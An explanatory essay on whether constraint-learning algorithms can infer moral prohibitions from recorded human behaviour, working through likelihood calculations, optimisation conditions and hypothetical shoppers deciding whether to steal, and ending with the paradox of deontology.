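# Whether human behaviour reveals moral prohibitions to constraint-learning algorithms

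## What constraint-learning algorithms infer and what a moral prohibition is

Constraint inference is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm receives recordings of someone pursuing a goal and infers which acts are off limits to that person. The evidence is that the person never does certain things that would help them reach the goal. If a driver in a hurry never exceeds 100 km/h on an empty road, there is probably a speed limit. Researchers developed these methods mainly for robots and self-driving cars, where the rules concern obstacles, speeds and distances. People also follow moral rules, and it is an open question whether an algorithm could infer those rules from behaviour in the same way.

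Suppose cameras in a department store film several hundred shoppers, and none of them steals or assaults anyone. Shoppers want goods and would rather keep their money, so people with nothing to hold them back would often pocket a small item. A rule against stealing would explain why nobody did, and so would fear of the store detective. But hitting a stranger does not help anyone shop, so people with no rule against violence would have behaved much as these shoppers did. An algorithm could therefore infer something about theft from the film but almost nothing about assault, although most people would call assault the worse offence.

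Real shoppers sometimes steal. *Observational Study of Shoplifting* (Buckle and Farrington, 1984) reports that two observers followed 503 randomly chosen customers through a small English department store in August 1981, and almost 2 per cent took things without paying. *Measuring Shoplifting by Systematic Observation* (Buckle and Farrington, 1994) describes a repeat of the study in Bedford, where 6 of 502 customers stole. For *Who Actually Steals* (2004), Dabney, Hollinger and Dugan watched 1,365 shoppers in an American drug store over closed-circuit television. Slightly more than 8 per cent stole, according to the University of Florida's *Study shows shoplifters more readily identified by behavior, not race* (2005). A film without a single theft is therefore a simplification, and the exceptions matter for some of the algorithms.

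### Describing the shop to an algorithm

Researchers usually describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of choices made one after another. The model lists the possible states, which in the shop would cover where the customer stands, what is in the basket and coat pocket, and what the customer has paid for. It also lists the actions open to the customer in each state, such as picking up a jar, pocketing it, paying or leaving. Transitions give the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward function assigns each step a number based on how well it serves the goal. A shopper's reward might be the value of the goods taken home, minus the money and time spent.

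In symbols, *S* is the set of states, *A*ₛ the set of actions available in state *s*, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) the probability of arriving in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for that step. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, ξ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, …), so one customer's visit from entrance to exit is one demonstration and the customer is the demonstrator. Its total reward is

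*R*(ξ) = Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The usual assumption is that demonstrators maximise this total, or come close to doing so.

In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many constraint-learning methods put the same limit on the rules they can learn. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021), for instance, covers only constraints that ignore earlier states and actions. Walking out of a shop with a jar is theft only if the customer has not paid. If the modeller leaves payment out of the state, such a method cannot express the rule against theft, however much film it learns from.

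The algorithm first needs a nominal model, which describes the situation and the demonstrator's goal without any prohibition. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways of getting one. The first is to write a deliberately broad model. Their generic model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², and the algorithm then narrows it to fit a particular car that never exceeds 100 km/h or 4 m/s². The second is to record behaviour before the constraint exists and use that as a baseline. They recorded people walking across an empty space, then inferred an obstacle from later recordings made with it in the way.

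The second way can't be used for theft, because it would require film of the same public in a shop where stealing was allowed. The researcher has to write the nominal model by hand, and what the algorithm infers depends on what the model includes. For example, if the model leaves out the risk of arrest, the algorithm will infer a rule from behaviour that was due to fear of arrest.

### Inferring a reward and inferring a constraint

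Constraint inference grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that gets high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and searches for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. This problem has no unique solution because, as Scobee and Sastry point out, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions to get a useful answer.

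In constraint inference the reward function is usually part of the input, and the unknown is a set *C* of forbidden or impossible state-action pairs. Adding *C* to the nominal model means striking those pairs from the menu, so that in each state the demonstrator can choose only from

*A*ₛ(*C*) = { *a* in *A*ₛ : (*s*, *a*) not in *C* }.

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm looks for the set of constraints that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Many later methods reach a similar result iteratively. They compute the behaviour that earns the most reward under the constraints found so far, compare it with the demonstrations, and mark as forbidden the places where the computed behaviour goes and the demonstrator does not. They repeat these steps until the computed behaviour matches the demonstrations.

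Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a goal quickly and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is the better route in the simulator, but in the real world a lion is sitting on it. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. The algorithm's model doesn't include the lion, but the demonstrator keeps choosing the slower route, so the algorithm infers that the lower bridge is off limits. A robot that follows this constraint will avoid the lion, but the algorithm hasn't inferred why the demonstrator avoided the bridge.

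Taking the reward as known helps because many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations equally well, and fixing the reward rules out many of these pairs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The shortest route to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain place, while the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The demonstrator always takes the second. This behaviour could come from a constraint that forbids entering the place, or from a penalty in the reward for going there, say 1.5, which would bring the shortest route down to 8.5.

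The difference appears only when the situation changes. If the detour earns 8 instead of 9, a demonstrator under the constraint still takes it, but one who only weighs the penalty switches to the short route, which is now better at 8.5. Film of a shop with ordinary prices and temptations is like the first situation, because we cannot use it to tell customers who would never steal from those who have not yet found anything worth stealing.

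In robotics, the assumption of a known reward is often harmless. Peng and Billard (2024) defend it in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, arguing that the goal may simply be the shortest path or the shortest time. They also require that the reward contain no penalty for breaking the unknown constraint. Some methods estimate reward and constraint together, but a known reward remains a common starting point. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), for example, assume one in the main problem of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* and treat the unknown-reward case in an appendix. The assumption is much stronger when the demonstrators are human. A customer may dislike stealing, feel sorry for the shopkeeper or enjoy being honest. Someone has to decide whether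 those feelings belong in the reward or in the constraint, which settles in advance much of what the algorithm was supposed to find out.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that no gain can justify crossing. A soft constraint is one that the demonstrator may cross at a cost, or need keep only on average. The usual formulation gives each state-action pair a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) as well as a reward, and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget ε:

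E[ Σₜ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] ≤ ε.

If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the demonstrator can never do anything that has a cost, so the constraint is hard. With a positive budget, some visits may exceed it as long as others fall far enough below it to compensate.

Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a hard constraint, which seems the natural form for "never steal", only if every demonstration respects it. The six thieves in Bedford would therefore have been enough to keep it from learning the rule against theft that the other 496 customers followed. A soft constraint can accommodate the thefts. If a visit counts as 1 when it includes a theft and 0 otherwise, and discounting is ignored, a budget of 0.02 fits the Bedford figures. But that budget would permit one theft in every fifty visits, and nobody holds that moral view. The figure combines many people who never steal with a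 few who do.

### Why learn rules from behaviour at all

Much of the appeal of constraint learning is that it might recover rules nobody has written down. Anwar and colleagues note that a person told to drive somewhere quickly will still obey the traffic rules and avoid endangering passers-by, because people share unspoken constraints that a machine lacks. They argue that the goal is often easy to specify, and that the hard part is listing what not to do on the way. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers settling on speeds and gaps that suit the traffic, the weather and local social norms. Writing such limits as formulas would be laborious, and the formulas would probably be wrong.

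The other attraction is that a constraint learned from one task might carry over to others. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) observes that a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou and colleagues, 2018) had made the same case for a self-driving car, which must keep clear of an accident wherever it is heading. Moral rules seem to carry over in the same way, since the rule against stealing is the same in a bakery as in a bookshop.

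Kim and colleagues warn that the constraint-learning problem usually has many solutions and that algorithms tend to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. No customer in the film crawls along the aisles, so an algorithm could forbid crawling as well as theft. They propose using demonstrations of many different tasks, because an act that is useless for one task may be useful for another, and demonstrating it shows that it is permitted.

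The second complication is that even when the algorithm works well, the constraint it learns generally covers more than the failures themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, the algorithm recovers the set of states from which failure has become inevitable. For a car driving through a forest, this set includes the trees and also every combination of position and speed from which the car can no longer avoid hitting them. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of those states, so the learned constraint depends partly on the demonstrator's abilities and may not suit someone with different ones.

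### Moral prohibitions and their neighbours

A moral prohibition is a moral requirement not to perform a kind of act, such as stealing or hitting someone without provocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts decades in which philosophers tried to define what makes a requirement moral and came nowhere near consensus. It also describes a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised in the 1970s. Turiel and his collaborators asked children whether an act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time. The children typically answered yes for hitting and stealing, and no for chewing gum in class. Critics have objected that people in some cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral, but the two questions are a workable way to distinguish moral prohibitions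 from other prohibitions.

A convention fails the test, since using first names at school becomes acceptable once the head teacher allows it. A law depends on authority too, because a legislature can repeal it. Laws and moral prohibitions often overlap, and stealing is both illegal and, to most people, wrong in itself. A habit need not involve any requirement. If nearly every customer turns left on entering the shop, someone who turns right has done nothing wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, people who see themselves as bound by a rule treat it as a reason to act, whereas an outsider can describe a habit completely without mentioning anyone's reasons. A physical obstacle, such as a locked cabinet, leaves people no choice.

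Scobee and Sastry's formalism represents all of these in the same way. In their car example, a speed limit explains why some speeds are missing from the data and a weak engine explains why some accelerations are, and both enter the set *C* in the same form. That is enough for a robot that has to drive the car, but it is a serious gap for learning morality, because Turiel's test depends on what would happen if the authority changed its mind or the scene moved elsewhere. Film from one shop on ordinary days does not supply that information, though film from many shops and schools under different rules might supply some of it.

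People may follow even a moral requirement for different reasons. On the deontological reading, the customers refrain from stealing because it is a forbidden kind of act. They would refrain even if a theft would do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on the most familiar deontological theories, some choices are wrong however good their effects. On the consequentialist reading, the customers refrain because they expect a theft to turn out worse than the alternatives, counting its effects on the shopkeeper and everyone else. They would steal if they came to expect a better result from it.

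Both sorts of customer normally pay and go home, and so does a customer who is only afraid of the store detective. This raises two questions. The first is whether people's avoidance of an act shows that it is forbidden. The second is whether, if it does, the avoidance also shows why they keep the rule.

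## How much the absence of an act shows

The film of the shop held more evidence about theft than about assault. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm measures such differences by calculating how probable the demonstrations would be with and without a given constraint.

### From rewards to probabilities

The calculation rests on a model of imperfect goal-seekers that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. People in this model are likelier to do what earns them more, but they don't always do the best thing. The probability of a trajectory ξ, meaning everything a demonstrator does from start to finish, is

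*P*(ξ) = exp(β*R*(ξ)) / *Z*

if the trajectory is possible at all, and zero if it isn't. The number β measures how closely people stick to the goal. At β = 0 they behave at random, and as β grows they come close to always choosing the best trajectory. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward, so it drops out of the later formulas. *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*(ξ)) over every possible trajectory, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

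Suppose a customer in a shop can only buy a jar, leave with nothing or pocket a jar, and the values of exp(*R*) for these visits are 70, 28 and 2. *Z* is then 100, so the model predicts that 2 per cent of customers will pocket a jar. If a constraint rules out pocketing, *Z* falls to 98 and each honest visit becomes more probable by a factor of 100/98. The probability of buying, for example, rises from 70 per cent to 70/98, or about 71.4 per cent.

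Now take a set *D* of *N* demonstrations by people who acted independently. If none of them breaks the constraint *C*, the probability of the whole set is

*P*(*D* | *C*) = Π exp(*R*(ξ)) / *Z*(*C*)ᴺ,

where Π multiplies over the demonstrations and *Z*(*C*) adds up only the trajectories that *C* allows. If even one demonstration breaks *C*, the probability is zero. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally plausible beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the most probable constraint is the one that makes *P*(*D* | *C*) largest. The algorithm takes the rewards as given, so the numerator is the same for every constraint that the demonstrators kept, and only *Z*(*C*) can vary. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability from the nominal model without removing any demonstration. The derivation is exact only where each action has a certain result, and Scobee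 and Sastry offer it as an approximation where chance plays a small part.

### Five hundred shoppers

Let *p* be the total probability, under the nominal model, of the trajectories that a constraint would remove. This is the share of demonstrations in which we would expect the forbidden act if nothing forbade it. Scobee and Sastry had to adapt Ziebart's algorithm to calculate *p*, because the original counted every occurrence of an act, so a customer who pocketed five jars would have counted five times.

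Removing those trajectories leaves *Z*(*C*) = (1 − *p*)*Z*. If none of the *N* demonstrations contains the act, everything else cancels:

*P*(*D* | forbidden) / *P*(*D* | permitted) = 1 / (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table applies this to 500 shoppers, none of whom does any of the three things listed. The expected rates are invented for illustration.

| Act | Expected rate *p* | Ratio after 500 shoppers | Shoppers needed for a ratio of 20 |
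|---|---|---|---|
| Pocketing goods | 0.02 | about 24,000 to 1 | about 150 |
| Hitting a stranger | 0.001 | 1.6 to 1 | about 3,000 |
| Poisoning the water supply | 0.000001 | 1.0005 to 1 | about 3 million |

A ratio of 24,000 would convince nearly anyone that something keeps customers from stealing, but a ratio of 1.0005 would barely change anyone's mind. Someone who began by thinking that poisoning the water was equally likely to be forbidden or permitted would finish the film 50.01 per cent sure that it was forbidden. The film is almost no evidence either way.

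Reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 3/*p* demonstrations, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how tempting the act is, and the act's gravity matters only if it changes the temptation. Hardly anyone has a reason to do many of the worst things a person could do, so demonstrations provide the least evidence about the prohibitions that most people would consider most important.

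### Forbidding everything that nobody did

The ratio is above 1 for any *p* greater than zero, so forbidding an act that nobody performed always makes the demonstrations at least slightly more probable, even if the prohibition is silly. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if the algorithm may choose any set of state-action pairs, its best answer is always to forbid every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations. In the shop, it would forbid whistling as well as poisoning. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution, and it is the excess of caution that Kim and colleagues warn about.

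One remedy is to let the algorithm choose only from a library of plausible constraints. This assumes that whoever compiled the library already knew roughly what people forbid. If the library contains a rule against poisoning but none against whistling, the algorithm will report the rule against poisoning because even a ratio of 1.0005 favours it, although the 500 shoppers' behaviour contributed almost nothing to that result.

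Broad categories raise a similar difficulty. Scobee and Sastry allow constraints on features, so a single constraint can rule out every act that has a certain property. Suppose one candidate is "never pocket goods" and another is "never wrong another person", which covers both pocketing goods and poisoning the water. The broader rule has an expected rate of 0.020001 and the narrower one 0.02, so observing 500 honest shoppers favours the broader rule by only about 1.0005 to 1. An algorithm with only the broader rule available would forbid poisoning with great confidence, based on evidence about theft. People may well generalise in a similar way, but the algorithm's generalisation here comes from the modeller's choice of categories.

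Another remedy is to penalise large sets of constraints. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the logarithm of the probability removed, minus α|*C*|, where |*C*| is the number of forbidden items and α is the penalty for each. They give an example of three constraints that fit the same recorded path equally well. Only one of them blocks a shorter route and so explains why the demonstrator took a longer one, and the penalty favours keeping only that constraint. The approach is still in use. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding the minimal set of constraints that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.

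A size penalty rests on the assumption that prohibitions are few and that an unnecessary one is a mistake. This is reasonable for obstacles in a warehouse, but moral codes contain many prohibitions that make no difference on an ordinary day. The penalty is the same for each prohibition, while the benefit of including one is smaller when the forbidden act is expected less often, so rules against acts that almost nobody would commit are dropped first.

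Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time. At each step their algorithm picks the state, action or feature that would remove the most remaining probability, and it stops when the next constraint would improve the fit too little. They prove that this quick search always removes at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of constraints of the same size would remove.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated grid of 9 by 9 squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right corner and prefers short paths. It can move one square in any direction, including diagonally, unless a constraint stops it. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, but it missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move anyway, so its absence from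 the demonstrations was little evidence of a rule, even though the rule was as real as the others in the simulation. The absence of poisoning is little evidence of a rule against it for the same reason.

The stopping rule is also stricter than it looks. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and in the grid they stopped adding constraints when a new one reduced it by 0.1 or less. It follows from their formulas that forbidding an unobserved act reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.1 only if *p* is above about 9.5 per cent. In the shop *p* is 2 per cent, so the algorithm would not forbid theft, even though the behaviour of 500 honest shoppers is 24,000 times as probable if theft is forbidden. Filming 50,000 shoppers would not help, because by design this measure does not depend on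 the number of demonstrations. A modeller could lower the threshold, but in the grid lower thresholds made the algorithm infer more constraints that did not exist, especially when it had fewer than ten demonstrations.

### Constraints that do not bind

Optimisation theory reaches the same result without any probabilities. Suppose someone chooses *x* to maximise a reward *R*(*x*) while keeping *c*(*x*) ≤ 0. Under mild conditions, the best permitted choice comes with a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, such that

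∇*R*(*x*) = λ∇*c*(*x*) and λ*c*(*x*) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the slope in each direction. The multiplier λ measures how much reward the person would gain if the limit were slightly looser. Zhang and colleagues explain that under the equation on the right, called complementary slackness, λ must be zero if the choice is strictly inside the limit, where *c*(*x*) is below zero. The constraint then drops out of the equation on the left, leaving the condition for the best choice without a constraint.

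Suppose two drivers are on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. The first has a reward of −(*v* − 120)², so she would like to go at 120 but drives at 100, and the limit's multiplier is 40. The second has a reward of −(*v* − 80)², so he drives at 80 and the multiplier is zero. A recording of the second driver would look the same if the limit were 150 or if there were no limit.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, built an algorithm on these conditions. It searches for all the constraints under which the demonstrations satisfy the equations. It can then check whether the demonstrations are consistent with a given state being safe, and whether they are consistent with it being unsafe. If only one is consistent, the algorithm classifies the state accordingly, and if both are, it leaves the state undetermined.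 How many states it can classify depends on the demonstrations, which, Chou and colleagues write, "should interact with the constraint". For the slower driver, it would leave every speed above 80 undetermined.

These equations compare a choice only with others very close to it, so they can miss constraints that matter. The traveller who crosses the upper bridge because a lion is sitting on the lower one never comes near the lion, so the equations may give the lion a multiplier of zero. Comparing the chosen route with distant alternatives makes the lion's effect detectable. Chou and colleagues prove that if the demonstrations are the best overall, and the algorithm can examine every better alternative, it learns at least as much about what is forbidden as it does from the local equations. In one of their examples, the algorithm learns nothing about what is forbidden from the local equations,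 but the wider comparison identifies a whole forbidden area. Even the widest comparison cannot reveal a prohibition on something that nobody wants to do, because lifting it would not change anyone's best choice.

The two accounts are consistent, because perfect optimisers correspond to a very large β in Scobee and Sastry's model. As β grows, the expected rate of any act that is not worth doing falls to zero, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The behaviour of imperfect people does give weak evidence of prohibitions that hardly ever matter, because somebody might otherwise have done the forbidden act by mistake or on a whim, but it takes millions of demonstrations to detect.

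### Where the expected rate comes from

The film doesn't show what shoppers would do if stealing were allowed, so the expected rate *p* comes from the nominal model. Small changes to that model can alter *p* enormously.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shop where an agent with 50 dollars can buy a trinket for 30 or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent. A thief who is caught loses 100, and each moment in the shop costs 0.1. If we ignore that small charge, buying earns 30 and stealing earns 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing earns more whenever that chance is below 30 per cent. Arnold and colleagues use the example to warn that an algorithm that learns from thieves will learn to steal.

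Now suppose that real customers in such a shop all pay. If the modeller puts the chance of getting caught at 10 per cent, stealing earns 50 and buying earns 30. The model therefore predicts that nearly everyone will steal, and the honest customers look like overwhelming evidence of a rule. At 50 per cent, stealing earns only 10, so the model predicts that nearly everyone will pay, and the same customers provide little evidence of a rule.

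The assumed value of β, which represents how careful the modeller takes people to be, matters just as much. Suppose the nominal reward ranks a visit with a theft 4 points below an honest visit, and customers have no other options. With β = 1, the expected rate of theft is 1.8 per cent, and a film of 500 honest customers favours a prohibition by about 8,700 to 1. With β = 2, the expected rate is 0.03 per cent, and the same film favours a prohibition by only 1.2 to 1.

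A more serious problem is that the algorithm can mistake people's disinclination to do something for a rule against it. A toddler in a pushchair is holding an open bag of sweets, and none of 500 passing customers takes one. A nominal reward that counts only goods, money and time might predict that 5 per cent would take a sweet, which gives a ratio of more than 100 billion to 1 in favour of a prohibition. But most adults have no wish to take sweets from a toddler. If sympathy alone would keep the rate down to 1 in 10,000, the correct ratio is only 1.05 to 1. Similarly, nobody eats the half-finished sandwich on a café table, although it is free and nourishing, and a model that leaves out disgust will infer a rule against eating it.

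This is the same ambiguity as in the choice between the routes worth 10 and 9, and it is why *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* assumes a known cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). A lack of skill could also be mistaken for a prohibition. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that, if the demonstrators are poor at their task, its method would probably learn constraints under which their behaviour is optimal.

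Admitting uncertainty about the reward is more honest, but Chou and colleagues point out that it can only reduce what an algorithm learns about constraints, because it allows more explanations of the same behaviour. They show this with two recordings of an agent going around an obstacle. In one version, the algorithm knows that the agent wants a short path but not exactly how it weighs distance, which leaves 20 unknown numbers. It still recovers the obstacle completely. In the other version, there are only two unknown numbers, but they may be negative, so the agent might prefer long paths. That preference could explain the detour without any obstacle, so the algorithm learns nothing about the obstacle.

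Shoppers are closer to the agent whose motives are in doubt, and their feelings about stealing probably differ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for assuming that the reward is fully known and that all demonstrators are of one type. Its method groups the demonstrators, learns separate preferences for each group and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This could distinguish thrifty shoppers from hurried ones. It would help less with an aversion that nearly everyone feels, because a shared aversion and a shared rule predict much the same behaviour.

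### Norms and untried acts

Arnold and colleagues criticise a proposal to teach machines ethics by inverse reinforcement learning. An algorithm that learns by trial and error has to explore, but it shouldn't have to stab people to learn that stabbing is wrong. Learning from observation avoids such experiments, but the observer can't control which situations the demonstrators get into. It may never see what people do in some situations, and so never learn what it ought to do there. Arnold and colleagues argue that norms exist precisely so that people need not experience every possible state and action, because some are forbidden and nobody should try them. They add that even an observer who saw the right behaviour in every situation might know "what to do, but not why to do it".

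Arnold and colleagues' point is somewhat too broad as an objection to constraint inference. The method can infer a rule against stabbing without data on any stabbing or its consequences. It learns from the absence of acts, which can be very informative when an act is tempting, as with theft. Arnold and colleagues are right about situations that demonstrators seldom reach, and about acts that hardly anyone would choose even when they could.

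Their remark about the purpose of norms also explains why such gaps are not random. People who accept a norm tend to avoid situations where they might break it. They lock up poisons, fence reservoirs and raise children who do not consider stabbing an option. This lowers the expected rate that a modeller would estimate from ordinary life. A society that is very successful at preventing an act will have few recordings of people who could have committed it and held back.

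### Detours and resisted temptation

The best reply to this pessimism is that people sometimes give up a good deal to avoid an act, and a few such cases can be stronger evidence than many hours of uneventful film. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* rests on this idea. If a demonstrator has found the best permitted way to do a task, every better way must break some rule, because otherwise the demonstrator could have switched to it. The paper proves a version of this for parts of a trajectory and uses it to generate examples of forbidden behaviour that nobody has to carry out.

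*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* uses a grid of 25 squares, some of which form a forbidden U shape, to show how much can be learned from the paths that agents don't take. The agents take the shortest permitted path between various points. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares. The squares that four demonstrators cross must be permitted, which cuts the number to 256. Ruling out the sets that would have permitted a shorter path leaves only 3.

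No number of further demonstrations can distinguish those last three, because every shorter route through one of the two doubtful squares also passes through the other. A rejected shortcut shows that something along it is forbidden, but not which part. The work proves that for any agent that moves at most a distance Δ*x* in one step, the algorithm can be certain only about forbidden states within Δ*x* of the edge of the forbidden region. The interior stays uncertain because a route into it usually has to cross the outer layer, and a rule against that layer would be enough to keep the agent out.

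Something similar happens with moral rules. If a customer will not open a stranger's handbag, that refusal already explains why they don't use the bank card inside, so the unused card gives no separate evidence of a rule against using it.

A detour also has to be longer than carelessness can explain before it shows that a shorter route is forbidden. Suppose someone walks 110 metres although a route of 100 metres exists. If people always take the shortest permitted path, something on the shorter route must be off limits. If they often walk up to 20 per cent farther than they need to, only routes shorter than about 92 metres are certain to be forbidden, so the 100-metre route may be permitted.

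Resisted temptation works in much the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 500 shoppers find a dropped wallet of cash, and all 10 hand it in. If the nominal model predicts that half of all finders would keep the money, each honest finder doubles the odds of a prohibition, and together the 10 multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The other 490 shoppers provide no evidence about keeping wallets, since they didn't find one. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people had the opportunity and a reason to take it, which may be a tiny fraction of the people on film. Kim and colleagues' use of many different tasks helps here too, since it gives demonstrators more temptations to resist.

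Even a rule against poisoning the water could therefore leave evidence in behaviour, if someone with the means and a motive to break it were observed. Suppose an engineer at the waterworks is offered a fortune to do it and refuses. If the nominal model gives a 90 per cent chance that a person with no prohibition would accept, her refusal alone favours a prohibition by 10 to 1. It would take about 2.3 million ordinary shoppers to provide as much evidence. But the 90 per cent is the modeller's guess, and it is far too high if the model leaves out the engineer's horror at the thought of killing her neighbours.

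## Whether avoidance reflects a rule, a concern for outcomes, or neither

If the waterworks engineer turns down a fortune, her refusal doesn't show her reason. She may believe that poisoning people is forbidden at any price, or she may have weighed the deaths against the money. An observer can tell such explanations apart only in situations where they predict different acts.

### Three honest shoppers

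Ruth, Peter and Hanna each want a jar of honey. It is worth 8 to each of them and costs 3, so buying it would leave them 5 better off and stealing it would leave them 8 better off. Ruth has a hard prohibition on stealing. Peter has no such rule, but he would feel bad about stealing, and that feeling is worth −10 to him. Hanna counts every theft as a harm of 10, whoever commits it. All three buy the honey. For Peter and Hanna, stealing comes to 8 − 10 = −2, which is worse than 5, and Ruth never considers stealing an option.

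Now suppose the shop also sells a watch that is worth 20 to each of them and costs 15. Buying it would leave each of them 5 better off, and stealing it would leave them 20 better off. Peter and Hanna subtract 10 for the theft and are still left with 10, so they steal the watch, while Ruth buys it.

The final case is the honey again, except that two other people are about to walk out with stolen goods. If one of our shoppers leaves with an unpaid jar, the alarm will go off and the two thieves will panic and put everything back. Peter cares only about his own thefts, so he pays as before. Hanna scores stealing the honey at 8 − 10 = −2 and buying it while the two thefts happen at 5 − 20 = −15, so she steals it.

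| Situation | Ruth (rule) | Peter (personal penalty) | Hanna (harm of every theft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Watch | Pays | Steals | Steals |
| Honey, where one theft prevents two | Pays | Pays | Steals |

Film of ordinary honey-buying cannot distinguish Peter from Hanna, however much of it there is, because they make the same calculation. It can distinguish Ruth from Peter, but only very slowly. In the model of imperfect goal-seekers with β = 1, Peter would steal the honey about once in 1,100 visits, so 500 honest visits favour Ruth's rule over Peter's penalty by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1. A single payment for the watch favours Ruth's rule by about 150 to 1.

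But that ratio assumes a penalty of exactly 10, and someone with a penalty of 30 would pay for the watch too. If the permitted act is worth 5, refusing a gain of *G* shows only that the penalty is greater than *G* − 5. Refusing a finite gain, however large, therefore cannot prove that a prohibition is a hard constraint, which helps explain why algorithms that learn penalties can match those that learn constraints in simulations.

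It also matters who gains from the theft. If Peter steals the watch for himself, he may still think he did wrong, so the theft does not show that he lacks a moral rule against stealing. A theft that would do good, such as stealing medicine to save a stranger's life, is a better test of the deontological reading. It is still imperfect, because many deontologists think breaking a rule can be permissible when enough is at stake.

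The cases with the watch and the alarm seldom arise in ordinary life. Shops lock up their watches, and a customer who wants to stop a thief can usually call a member of staff. Ruth might do that too, since she can have a rule against stealing and still dislike other people's thefts. Reporting a thief therefore shows that a customer cares about theft in general, but not whether she would steal to prevent other thefts. This is one reason psychologists present people with artificial dilemmas.

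### Breaking a rule to prevent worse breaches

Ruth's behaviour in the case with the alarm may seem strange. If she thinks theft is so bad, why does she let two thefts happen when she could replace them with one? Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of deontology. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, discusses a version based on Robert Nozick's work, in which someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. You should kill the one if you ought to minimise violations of rights, a view Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". He contrasted it with the view that rights are side constraints, which you must not violate even to prevent more violations.

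A shopper who wanted above all to minimise the number of thefts would behave unlike Ruth, Peter or Hanna. She would pay for the watch, because no personal gain could make up for a theft, but she would steal the honey to prevent two thefts. How strict a rule is and whose acts it covers are therefore separate matters, and the two cases test them separately. The watch case tests whether a gain can outweigh the rule, while the alarm case tests whether the shopper is also concerned about other people's thefts.

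Ruth and Peter both have act-based rules, which are against bringing about an outcome oneself but not against letting it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Two broken promises seem worse than one, but according to common sense, Abe should keep his promise, other things being equal. One defence, associated with the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that people are specially responsible for what they do, but not for what they allow others to do.

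The philosopher Christopher Howard offers another defence. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard argues that killing the sixth is wrong because that person has a kind of value that rules out using them as a mere means. He thinks refusing in order to keep your own hands clean would be self-indulgent. But both motives lead to the same refusal, so we could not tell which one somebody had by watching them refuse.

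Philosophers also disagree about whether this sort of case separates deontology from consequentialism. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that a deontologist need not tell people to be especially concerned with their own acts, or disagree with a consequentialist about which acts are right. If he is correct, the alarm tests how far a shopper's concern extends, but her answer doesn't settle which kind of theory she accepts.

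### Rewriting a rule as a ranking of outcomes

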